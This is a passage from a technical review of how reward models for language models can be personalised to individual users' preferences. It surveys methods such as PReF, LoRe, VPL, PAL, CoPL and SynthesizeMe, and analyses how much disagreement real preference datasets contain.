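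Two answers are enough to estimate τ but not the average reward, because persistent disagreement depends only on the mean and variance of p, while the average reward depends on every power of p in the series. Repeats on this scale are rare in existing data. Aiyer and Shao note that a 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a public site for comparing models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. One of their methods varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a constant number on average, though some users must still answer many times.

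### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times carry information that anonymous choices lack. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology. The model treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that drifts at rate v, the gap between the person's rewards for A and B. The person chooses A when the total reaches a boundary b, and B when it reaches −b. The chance of choosing A is σ(2bv), so the choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model.

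The average decision takes (b/v) tanh(bv) units of time, or b² for someone indifferent. This time is the same for v and −v, so opposite preferences don't cancel out in average decision times as they do in votes. If b is 1, people who pick their preferred response 90% of the time take 27% less time on average than indifferent people.

Echenique and colleagues recover the population's average v from one anonymous choice and response time per person. They code each choice as ±1 and multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time. For a given v and boundary b, choice and time are independent, and the choice averages tanh(bv). For the weighted choice to average v, the weight must therefore average v / tanh(bv), and they prove that only one smooth function does this for every v. They estimate b from the fastest responses, whose frequency depends mainly on b.

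The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, so a hasty annotator with a low boundary would look like someone with strong preferences. It also needs to account separately for time spent reading two long responses, which Echenique and colleagues discuss as an extension. Their real data came from 98 people choosing between money now and more money later. The method's estimate of the direction of the average preference had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. That is a small gain on a much simpler task than judging AI responses. The method also estimates only the population's average preference, not any one person's.

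### Estimating the spread of rewards

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, take a different approach that needs no new data. They call anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", which includes the user's identity, lapses of judgement and the instructions given to raters. Their reward model gives each response a distribution of possible scores. In one version this is a normal distribution, and the chance that A beats B is

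Φ((mean_A − mean_B) / √(variance_A + variance_B)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If people split evenly on one pair, the two responses could have equal mean scores with any variances, so the model learns the spread from many comparisons. A response with a wide spread beats weak responses less often, and strong responses more often, than one with the same mean and a narrower spread. But a response that each person judges inconsistently can produce the same pattern as one that people consistently disagree about. The model also draws the scores of A and B independently, so it doesn't represent whether the people who like A are the same people who dislike B. It can flag a response that people may disagree about, but it can't estimate any one person's reward.

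Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which some raters were told to prefer helpful responses and others to prefer harmless responses. The model detected the conflict without data on which instructions applied. Penalising responses with a wide spread also made the reward model less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The hidden context here was the raters' instructions, so a wide spread need not reflect a difference in values.

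### Why real annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined pairs on which annotators disagreed in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They developed a list of causes of disagreement from 100 such pairs per dataset, and three of the researchers then classified 50 more from each. A disagreement could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
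|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Style is the most common cause in the table, which is encouraging for personalisation. But the researchers assigned the causes by reading the pairs themselves, and they agreed with each other only moderately. Different annotators judged each pair, so the analysis doesn't show whether someone who chose the shorter answer would do so again.

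Persistent disagreement can also have causes other than values. In one comparison, the model was asked to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One response described the server and the other imitated its command line, so annotators who read the request differently could consistently prefer different responses. Someone who can't spot a mathematical error may prefer the wrong answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, and both would pass a consistency test. They recommend fixing the question in such cases instead of personalising the model.

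Standard reward models tend to miss disagreement whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues found that these models predicted similar reward gaps for pairs that divided annotators and pairs they agreed on, even when trained on every annotator's label. A model that could fit each pair freely should predict a small gap for a split vote, but real models generalise from other pairs, where length or format may have predicted the winner. Reward models that output distributions were better at identifying divided pairs. Their chance of ranking a random divided pair as more contentious than a random agreed one was 16 percentage points higher.

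### How consistently people repeat their answers

Some answers may reflect no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. They distinguish such "non-attitudes" from preferences that people construct on the spot, which carry some information but shift with wording and context. In their analysis of human ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts. Removing purely random noise should rarely change the majority so much. Filtering out these annotators also changes whose values the labels represent.

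*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly tests whether people repeat their own judgments. Ten people returned after three days to rejudge 75 pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, with a rate of 74% when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few answers, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. Each person judged responses only to their own queries, so there is no rate of disagreement between people to compare with the overall rate, and τ cannot be estimated.

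Taken at face value, a repeat rate of 68% limits how well any model could predict these people's choices. If they favour one response equally strongly on every pair, they pick it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a perfect model of each person would be right 80% of the time. If they are instead certain about 36% of pairs and guess on the rest, a perfect model would be right only 68% of the time. Other mixtures give accuracies in between.

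People's answers can change with the way a question is asked, even within one sitting. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 returning PRISM participants talked to four language models, then rated and ranked them. Participants ranked their highest-rated model first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. Their general preferences looked much steadier. When they were shown what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their views. Agreeing with one's own words is easier than reproducing a choice, but people can also hold a stable general preference and be unsure which of two responses satisfies it.

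## How do models infer one person's reward function from a few comparisons?

A new user may answer only ten or twenty comparisons, and some of the answers will be inconsistent. Most models therefore learn nearly all of the reward function from other people's choices and use the new user's answers to estimate the small part that remains. What that part is varies between models, and it determines which differences between people a model can represent.

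### One model per user

Training a separate reward model for each person requires no assumptions about how people resemble one another. Such a model can represent any set of tastes, but Shenfeld and colleagues note that training one typically takes thousands of comparisons, far more than most users would provide.

A separate reward model for each person has far more weights than a few comparisons can determine. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a pretrained reward model that represents each prompt and response as 4,096 numbers. Even if a developer trains only the final layer, which gives each number a weight, there are 4,096 weights to estimate for every user. Fifteen comparisons constrain those weights along at most 15 directions. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, separate models needed about 25 times as much data per person as a design that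 shared most of its parameters across users.

### Weighted sums of learned features

A more economical design assumes that people judge responses by the same few qualities and differ only in how much they care about each. The reward is

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_ud φ_d(x, y).

Here φ is a neural network that turns a prompt and response into d numbers, called features, and w_u is the user vector, with one weight per feature. All users share φ, but each has their own w_u. Eldagla and colleagues' formula has this form, with w_u split into a shared average and each user's deviation from it.

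Recommender systems have long relied on the same assumption. In a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, each entry is how much that user likes that film. If d features explain everyone's tastes, then d numbers per user and d numbers per film determine the whole table, so a service can fill in the missing entries from a few known ones. Bose and colleagues point out that language models can produce far too many responses for each to have its own column. The network φ avoids this problem by computing the features from the text, so it also works for responses nobody has seen before.

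Training works as follows:

1. Give each user in the training data a vector with some starting values.
2. For each comparison, compute the reward gap w_u · [φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)].
3. Adjust the network and the vectors together to minimise −log σ(gap), averaged over the comparisons.

Ana's answer to a comparison changes her vector and the shared network, but not Ben's vector. Adding a new user with the network frozen uses the logistic regression mentioned earlier, which has no misleading local minima. Joint training in step 3 does have them, because it multiplies two unknowns.

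Three groups proposed this design at about the same time in 2025. Barreto and colleagues call theirs the reward-feature model, Shenfeld and colleagues call theirs PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization), and Bose and colleagues call theirs LoRe (low-rank reward modelling). Li, Lipton and Leqi had already suggested using a user's vector as the final layer of a reward model in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024). That gives the same formula, though they tested a different design.

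| Model | Network that computes the features | Constraint on the user vector |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model | A 2-billion-parameter language model with one output per feature | None in the basic formula |
| PReF | A 0.5-billion-parameter language model with one output per feature | A penalty on large weights |
| LoRe | One trained layer on top of a frozen reward model | No negative weights, and the weights add up to 1 |

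LoRe also divides each training user's loss by their number of comparisons, so that people who answered many questions don't dominate the features.

The features and weights in such a model are not unique. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged, as does replacing two features with their sum and difference and adjusting the weights to match. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this let the values grow very large during training, which hurt performance, so they added a penalty on the squared size of the user vectors. The penalty fixes the scale but not the axes, so a single feature may not correspond to a quality anyone could name. When they rearranged PReF's features into the directions of greatest variation and asked GPT-4 to label them, some labels matched the traits of the simulated users, such as "Informal vs. Formal".

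PReF also computes its starting values from the training answers instead of choosing them at random. It arranges the answers in a table of users and pairs and applies singular value decomposition, a standard method for approximating a table with a few factors. Without this step, results varied much more from one training run to the next. The drawback is that several people must answer the same pairs. PRISM participants had no pairs in common because they wrote their own prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to add answers from language models playing the part of users, 50 for each prompt. On that dataset, with 40 answers from each new user, using more than six features brought little improvement.

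### A new user with two features and three answers

Suppose training has produced two features, formality and the number of caveats, and a new user answers three comparisons.

| Answer | How the chosen response differs in formality | How it differs in caveats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 |

Let f and c be the user's weights on formality and caveats. The reward gaps in favour of the chosen responses are f, −c and f + c, so the loss with PReF's penalty is

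−log σ(f) − log σ(−c) − log σ(f + c) + (λ/2)(f² + c²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Without the penalty, this loss has no minimum, because the weights f = 2 and c = −1 give every chosen response the higher reward, and each doubling of them makes all three choices more probable. The best weights are f = 0.69 and c = −0.11 with λ = 1, and f = 2.51 and c = −0.97 with λ = 0.1. Both fits imply that the user likes formality more than the user dislikes caveats, since in answer 3 the user accepted an extra caveat along with the extra formality.

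The two fits still give different predictions for some new comparisons. If response A is one unit more formal than response B but has three more caveats, the model with λ = 1 predicts a 59% chance that the user prefers A, and the model with λ = 0.1 predicts 40%. The user's answers show that they would accept one more caveat for one more unit of formality, but not whether they would accept three. The prediction therefore depends on the penalty, which a developer would normally set by testing several values on other users.

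The penalty also determines a user's reward function before they answer any comparisons. PReF's penalty pulls the weights towards zero, so every response would get the same reward. Penalizing deviations from the average user's weights would instead start the user with the shared reward model.

LoRe would fit the same three answers with f = 1 and c = 0, because its weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. To represent a dislike of caveats, it must have learned another feature in training that rises as the number of caveats falls. Making the weights add up to 1 also prevents a few consistent answers from producing huge weights, so LoRe needs no penalty on large weights. However, no user's reward gap can be larger than the largest gap in any single feature, so the feature gaps must be large enough to fit the people with the strongest preferences.

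A weighted sum is also convenient for steering a language model. Bose and colleagues describe methods that train one language model per feature and combine them using the user's weights, so a developer doesn't need to train a new one for each person.

### Tests of the linear design

Barreto and colleagues tested the reward-feature model on the simulated users described earlier, who each like or dislike each of 13 properties of a text, giving 8,192 possible combinations. They trained the model on simulated raters' choices in about 61,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and responses. The model was not given the 13 properties, so it had to learn its own features. After 10 answers from each of 500 new users, a version with 32 features correctly predicted about 70% of their choices on held-out comparisons.

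Several alternatives failed with the same 10 answers:

- **A retrained final layer.** Starting from a shared reward model and retraining only its last layer for each user did no better than the shared model itself. If half of users like long answers and half dislike them, length doesn't help to predict pooled choices, so a shared model has little reason to represent it.
- **Small neural networks.** Networks with three or five hidden layers, which combined the user's parameters with the text in more complicated ways than a weighted sum, performed poorly. Barreto and colleagues suspect that they had too many parameters for 10 answers.
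- **Language models shown the answers in a prompt.** Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o predicted the users' choices no better than chance.

The test suited the reward-feature model because the simulated users ranked responses by a weighted sum of the responses' properties, as the model assumes. People don't normally care about some of these properties, such as the number of adverbs, so the language models' general knowledge of people was little help. Both language models date from 2024, and stronger ones may find such patterns more easily.

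Accuracy rose with the number of raters in the training data. With at least 32 features, accuracy hardly depended on how similar the users' tastes were. The shared model, however, did well only when users had similar tastes.

In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues replaced the simulated users with existing reward models, each trained on choices by real people. They left out one reward model at a time and predicted its choices from 50 of its answers. The reward-feature model matched or beat both the shared model and the retrained final layer in most cases. However, the test included only comparisons on which at least three of the eight or ten reward models disagreed with the majority, so it measured performance only where personalisation could help most.

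Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using features learned from simulated users. Each volunteer answered 15 comparisons, then chose between a default GPT-4o response and a personalised one for 15 more prompts. Volunteers chose the personalised response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This shows that the features transferred to real people, but not how much of the gain came from fitting each person's own preferences. Comparing the personalised responses with ones tuned to a different volunteer's weights would have helped to measure that.

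### Computing the user vector with an encoder

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, is one of the designs that the linear models set out to improve on. It trains a network, called an encoder, to read a user's answers and output the user vector directly:

1. A language model converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers.
2. A small network summarises each comparison the user has answered, including which response they chose.
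3. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each summary, combines the summaries into a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every entry of the user vector z.
4. The model draws z at random from the normal distribution with those means and standard deviations.
5. A second network takes z and the numbers for a new response, and outputs the reward r(x, y, z).

All users share the same networks, and only z differs between them. Adding a user takes one pass through the encoder and no training. This assumes that new users resemble those in the training data, because the encoder has learned to interpret only the patterns of answers found there. The reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum, so the effect of one taste can depend on the user's other tastes.

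Training maximises

E_z[log σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z))] − κ · KL(q(z | answers) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate predictions. In the second, q is the distribution that the encoder outputs, p is a prior distribution that is the same for every user, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. If the prior is a standard normal distribution, each entry of the vector contributes

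½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

This is zero when μ = 0 and s = 1, and the entry then contains no information about the user. With μ = 1 and s = 0.5 it is 0.82 nats, so the entry is worth using only if it improves predictions enough to offset that penalty. With κ = 1, the whole expression is a lower bound on the log of the choice's average probability over all possible user vectors, which would take too much computation to calculate exactly.

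The penalty keeps different users' vectors in the same region, so a new user's vector is likely to fall where the reward network was trained. It can also cause posterior collapse, in which the model learns to ignore the user vector because doing so lowers the total training loss.

In their language-model experiments, Poddar and colleagues set κ to 0.0001 for the pets dataset and to 0 for the datasets based on UltraFeedback. With κ = 0, no penalty stops the encoder from shrinking the standard deviations to almost zero, which removes the randomness. The UltraFeedback results are therefore evidence for the encoder but not for the penalty.

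Those experiments also had only two or four types of simulated user, so a vector of 512 or 1,024 entries needed to carry at most two bits of information. VPL still beat the shared model when a quarter of a user's answers were wrong, but only matched it when half were wrong. Barreto and colleagues note, however, that the tests covered only the kinds of user already in the training data. When they tried to reproduce the four-type test, the reward-feature model scored 61.6%, compared with the 61.5% reported for VPL.

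An encoder may also make poor use of additional answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two approaches on 84 types of simulated user, each with two traits, such as a preference for short responses. After 5, 10 and 20 answers, VPL scored 78%, 80% and 80%, while PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85%. (Their text describes these scores as measuring how well the models predict choices, but the table caption calls them win rates for the resulting responses.) Logistic regression refits the weights to every new answer, whereas how well an encoder uses extra answers depends on its training.

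VPL's rewards also varied greatly in scale from one user vector to another, which made it harder to train a single system for every user. Poddar and colleagues replaced each reward with the probability that the user would prefer that option to a random alternative. This probability is the Borda score for a single user, and it always lies between 0 and 1. The change improved results in simulated robot tasks, but they didn't try it on language models.

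### A stored vector for each known user

The design that Li and colleagues did test, called P-RLHF, stores a vector for every user in the training data and adjusts it along with the rest of the model. In one version, the vector is

e_u = e_0 + o_u,

where everyone shares e_0 and o_u is the user's own offset. The language model processes e_u as if it were an extra word at the start of the text, a technique known as a soft prompt, and then outputs the reward. This version assumes that each person departs from a common core in their own way. Another version makes e_u a weighted mixture of five shared vectors, which assumes that people are blends of a few types.

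For each comparison, the loss is

−α log σ(gap with e_u) − (1 − α) log σ(gap with e_0).

The second term trains the model to predict the same choice without the user's identity as input, which discourages it from attributing shared preferences to individuals. New users get e_0, which Li and colleagues did not adapt to each user's answers, so new users effectively have a shared reward model.

Unlike most early work, this study used real people's comparisons of Reddit post summaries. It trained on comparisons from the 10 most active workers, who supplied about 2,300 each, so it didn't test learning from a few answers. The version with individual offsets and α = 0.5 correctly predicted 61.7% of these workers' held-out choices, versus 60.3% for a shared reward model. With α = 1, which drops the generic term, accuracy fell to 58.6%.

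The gain may not have come from personalisation. Accuracy for workers outside the training data rose from 59.2% to 60.7%, about the same improvement, although the model used the generic vector for all of them. Modelling individual differences separately may have improved the estimate of the preferences everyone shares.

### Prototypes and ideal points

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, a design first released in 2024, borrow an idea that the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Each person has an ideal point, and they prefer whatever lies closer to it. In the version called PAL-A, the reward is

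r_u(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_u)‖², with a_u = w_u1 p_1 + … + w_uK p_K.

The network f places responses and people in the same space, and p_1 to p_K are prototypes, or typical ideal points. All users share f and the prototypes, but each has their own K weights. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1, so each user is a blend of the prototypes and can't be more extreme than all of them. To add a user, the developer fits only that user's weights.

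An ideal point can represent a preference for a moderate amount of something. If a user's ideal length is 300 words and length is measured in hundreds of words, responses of 100, 300 and 500 words have rewards of −4, 0 and −4. A weighted sum with length as its only feature would always favour either the longest or the shortest response.

The difference from a linear model is smaller than it looks. For a length ℓ and an ideal length a,

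−(ℓ − a)² = −ℓ² + 2aℓ − a².

The last term is the same for every response, so it has no effect on choices. What remains is a shared dislike of squared length and a personal weight of 2a on length. A linear model can therefore represent ideal points if its features include the squared terms. The version called PAL-B drops distances and lets the ideal depend on the prompt:

r_u(x, y) = f(y) · [w_u1 g_1(x) + … + w_uK g_K(x)],

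where each g_k is a network that outputs one prototype's ideal response to the prompt. Bose and colleagues point out that this is a special case of their own formula, with K features of the form f(y) · g_k(x).

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on the Reddit summaries, but with simulated choices in which most users preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. With two prototypes and 10 answers from each new user, PAL-B was right 92% of the time for new users and 93% for known ones. A variant of P-RLHF that trains the language model directly was right 91% of the time for known users but only 55% for new ones, because it gave all new users the same generic vector.

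That strongly supports adapting to new users, but it is a weak test of how well PAL represents people, because the model only had to learn which of two opposite tastes a user had. In Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison, which had 84 types of user, PAL scored only 61% after 20 answers.

### Borrowing vectors from similar users

Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *CoPL*, argue that the 2024 designs make too little use of the connections between users who gave the same answers. Their method starts with a graph, a network of points and links, in which users and responses are the points. A positive link joins a user to each response they chose, and a negative link joins them to each response they rejected. Every user and response has a vector, and the model repeatedly updates each vector using those it is linked to:

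new e_u = ψ(W e_u + sum of messages from chosen responses + sum of messages from rejected responses).

Here W is a learned matrix and ψ is a non-linear function. The messages are learned functions of the vectors at each end of a link. After one update, a user's vector reflects the responses they judged, and after two it also reflects other people who judged those responses. Two users can therefore have similar vectors without having answered the same question, if a chain of other users connects them. The graph model scores a response by e_u · e_r, the dot product of the user's and the response's vectors, and is trained with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

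The graph has no vector for a response that isn't in it, so CoPL also trains a language model as the reward model. It uses LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. Everyone shares one correction, and the user's vector selects one of eight others at each layer. This assumes that people with similar tastes can share the selected correction.

A new user's vector is a weighted average of the vectors of known users who chose at least one of the same responses:

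e_new = Σ_u v_u e_u, with v_u proportional to exp(L_u / T).

L_u is the log-probability of the new user's answers according to known user u's scores, and T controls how strongly the average favours the best matches. With T = 1, v_u is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that the new user has the same tastes as user u, if all the candidates were equally likely beforehand. The method needs no training for a new user, but it can't produce tastes outside the range of existing users, and new users must answer questions that other people have answered.

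Choi and colleagues simulated 10,000 users of two or four types, who answered an average of 8 or 16 pairs each from a pool of about 26,000. With four types and exactly 16 answers each, CoPL's accuracy on new responses was 62.6% for known users and 61.6% for new ones. A shared model reached about 56% for both, and none of the other personalised models exceeded 57.3%. Replacing the graph's vectors with separately learned ones reduced CoPL's accuracy for known users to 56.8%, so nearly all of the gain came from the graph. For new users, the weighted average was also more accurate than fitting a vector to their answers, which reached 59.2%.

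The graph model alone correctly predicted 90% of known users' choices on new pairings of responses already in the graph. Separate reward models for each type, trained using users' true types, were right only 61.5% of the time on new responses. In this task, working out whom a user resembled was therefore easier than judging how that type of person would rate an unfamiliar text, a difficulty Choi and colleagues attribute to the small language models they used. Real people don't fall into four equal types, so finding a user's closest matches would also be harder in practice.

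### Describing the user in words

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, replace the user vector with a written description, or persona. The method typically has 5 to 15 comparisons per user, and it sets some of them aside to check its guesses:

1. A language model guesses which response the user preferred in each of the other comparisons and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong guess. It repeats this on 10 random subsets and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the answers set aside.
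2. The language model turns these explanations into a persona.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the method tries 10 sets of the user's past comparisons as examples and again keeps the set that predicts best.

A language model then judges new comparisons:

predicted choice = LLM(x, A, B, persona_u, examples_u).

Each user has their own persona and examples, but all users share the language model and the instructions for writing personas. The method assumes that a written description can capture how people differ, and that the language model can already predict what someone who fits the description would prefer. It therefore doesn't need other users' data to define the possible tastes, though Ryan and colleagues used such data to improve the instructions.

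With so few answers, a bad explanation can easily pass the checks. Suppose the method sets aside five answers and tries 10 sets of explanations, all useless, so that the predictions from each set are independent random guesses. There is an 87% chance that at least one set will predict four or more of the five answers correctly.

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on real choices by 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and 723 PRISM participants. They kept only comparisons that divided five automated judges. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the full method raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. Examples alone did just as well, at 62.0% and 57.8%, while a persona alone gave 53.7% and 53.8%. Personas seemed more useful to an 8-billion-parameter model on Chatbot Arena. They raised its accuracy from 53.7% to 59.2%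 when the larger model had helped develop the instructions, although each figure has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

A persona has advantages over a list of numbers because a user can read and correct it, and another language model can use it without retraining. PRISM participants had also described what they wanted from an AI system, so the personas could be checked directly against those descriptions. GPT-4o-mini rated 56% of the 70-billion-parameter model's personas as strong matches for the user's own description, but it gave the same rating to 46% to 47% of personas paired with a random user. Many of the personas were evidently too general to distinguish between users.

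## What happens when most pairs in a dataset are consensus pairs?

Many of the tests described so far used simulated users with deliberately conflicting tastes. Ordinary preference data contain much more agreement, which gives a personalised model less to learn from and makes its accuracy harder to interpret.

### How much disagreement existing datasets contain

Dong and colleagues counted the disagreements in the three datasets they used to compare personalised models.

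| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any dissent | Pairs with at least 30% dissent | Users' agreement with the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

Of the three datasets, only TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries, contains human choices, and Dong and colleagues used only those of its five busiest annotators. The other two are synthetic. P-SOUPS has simulated users with opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, and responses generated to match those preferences, so its near-total disagreement comes from the design.

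Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models in place of users. At least one of them disagrees with the majority on 87% of pairs, but this figure makes the models look more divided than they are. A single model disagrees with the majority on 67% of pairs, about three-quarters of the disputed ones, and only 16% of pairs have three or more dissenters. Barreto and colleagues explain that the models tend to agree because each one already averages the preferences of many people.

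The TL;DR figures may partly reflect careless answers, since Dong and colleagues had no measure of how consistently the annotators chose. Five people with identical preferences who judged every pair would also produce the 49% and 27% if they all guessed on the same 42% of pairs and made a mistake 3.5% of the time on the rest.

Other datasets also contain more agreement than disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses on just 11% and 15% of pairs, respectively. When Poddar and colleagues simulated one user who cared about helpfulness and another who cared about honesty, the two disagreed on about 4,000 of UltraFeedback's 64,000 pairs, or 6%. Poddar and colleagues kept only those pairs, and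 *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) still builds two of its three test datasets the same way.

All these percentages depend on how many people judged each pair. If 10% of a population prefers the less popular response, a random group of five will include some dissent 41% of the time, and a group of eight 57% of the time.

### Room for personalisation

Even a perfect personalised model can improve on a shared reward model by at most the gap between the shared model's accuracy and the consistency of each user's own choices. Dong and colleagues call this gap the "room for personalisation". It grows as users disagree more with each other and shrinks as their own choices become less consistent.

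The majority vote gives a rough estimate of how much personalisation could improve accuracy, because no other single answer per pair can match more of the labels. In P-SOUPS it matches each user's choices 51% to 59% of the time, and the simulated users are perfectly consistent, so personalisation could add 41 to 49 percentage points. For people, Dong and colleagues suggest that consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9. If 0.9 is the highest accuracy any model could reach, personalisation could add 3 to 9 points in TL;DR. If it is instead the rate at which people repeat their answers, a perfect model could be right up to 95% of the time, and personalisation could add 8 to 14 points. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS and little on TL;DR.

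The accuracy of a majority vote is also inflated, because the majority includes the vote of the person it is meant to predict. If all five TL;DR annotators judged every pair, the average agreement implied by the table is about 85%. Predicting each annotator from the other four, and tossing a coin when those four split evenly, would be right only 77% of the time. A well-trained shared model might do better than four votes by learning from similar pairs, so its best accuracy is probably between 77% and 85%.

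The distortion is larger with fewer annotators. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) uses data with three human judgements per item and excludes items on which all three differ. The majority label matched individual annotators' labels 79.8% of the time for harmlessness and 76.7% for helpfulness. With three annotators, leaving out a person's own vote doubles the error, so the other two votes would correctly predict that person's label only about 60% of the time for harmlessness and 53% for helpfulness.

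### Why people agree so often

Some qualities matter to almost everyone. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate how important various qualities are in an AI model, from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Alignment with the person's values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. So when one response is clearly more accurate or better written, most people will choose it even if their other preferences differ.

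Dataset creators sometimes remove disagreement. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly, so Zhang and colleagues had to add those pairs back to count them.

The responses may also be too similar to bring out people's differences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected some of these responses to express contrasting values, such as secular versus traditional values, or self-expression versus "survival" (economic and physical security). Preferences varied widely within every country.

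The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses sampled from one model included at least one traditional response, and 30% included at least one survival-oriented response. A person with traditional values would usually have to choose between two secular responses, and might pick the clearer one. That choice may match everyone else's, even though the person would have preferred a traditional response that wasn't offered.

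Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that standard training methods struggled to learn preferences for any of these values from PRISM's responses, even though the responses came from 21 models. They therefore prompted a model to produce diverse responses and built the Community Alignment dataset from those.

### PRISM and the missing overlap

For the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people filled in a survey, and 1,396 of them then rated language models' responses in conversations they started themselves. The researchers asked each person to hold two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the person rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two responses at each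 turn for the person to rate. A researcher can turn these ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated response as the chosen one.

This design captures what people want to discuss, but parts of it make disagreement harder to find. The 8,011 conversations contained 27,172 turns, so about 70% of turns compared two responses from the same model. Kirk and colleagues report that these responses were more alike in style and content than responses from different models, and received closer ratings. They also told the models to use at most 50 words so that length would not dominate people's choices. Length and level of detail were the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so the limit probably removed many disputes about style.

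A more basic difficulty is that PRISM's participants didn't judge the same pairs, so nobody can count the disputed pairs from the original ratings. Shenfeld and colleagues note that the same is true of most available datasets.

Kirk and colleagues found that seven religious and seven irreligious participants had written prompts equivalent to "Does God exist?", and report that preferences still differed between people when the prompt was fixed. This is evidence of real disagreement, but participants who sent the same prompt could receive different responses, which may explain some of the difference.

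Topics also varied by type of participant. For example, older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones. If someone asks only about elections and prefers cautious answers, the data aren't enough to tell whether that person likes caution in general or most people would want it on that topic. A model could then mistake a widely shared preference for a personal one.

### Where the training signal goes

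Suppose that 90% of pairs are consensus pairs, that users split evenly on the other 10%, and that everyone answers consistently. A model that gives both responses a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 on every comparison. A shared reward model can reduce this loss to almost zero on the consensus pairs but can't reduce it on the disputed ones. It therefore achieves 90% of the possible improvement without any information about individual users.

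Disputed pairs matter more later in training, because the gradient from a comparison shrinks as the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred response. Once that probability reaches 95% for every consensus pair, the gradient is 0.05 for each consensus pair and 0.5 for each disputed pair. The disputed pairs then contribute slightly more than half of the total, though they are a tenth of the data.

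Real users, however, make mistakes, and these also produce large gradients. If users choose the response they like less on 10% of consensus pairs, these mistakes are 9% of all answers, while real disagreement with the shared model's choice on disputed pairs is only 5%. Nearly two-thirds of the answers that the shared model gets wrong are then mistakes, so a personalised model that uses user vectors to fit all of them will partly fit noise. If the model is penalised for using the vector, as VPL is, the small benefit of using it may not outweigh the penalty, which encourages posterior collapse.

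### Why overall accuracy hides failure

In the same example, a perfect shared model is right on every consensus pair and on half of the answers to disputed pairs. Its accuracy is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

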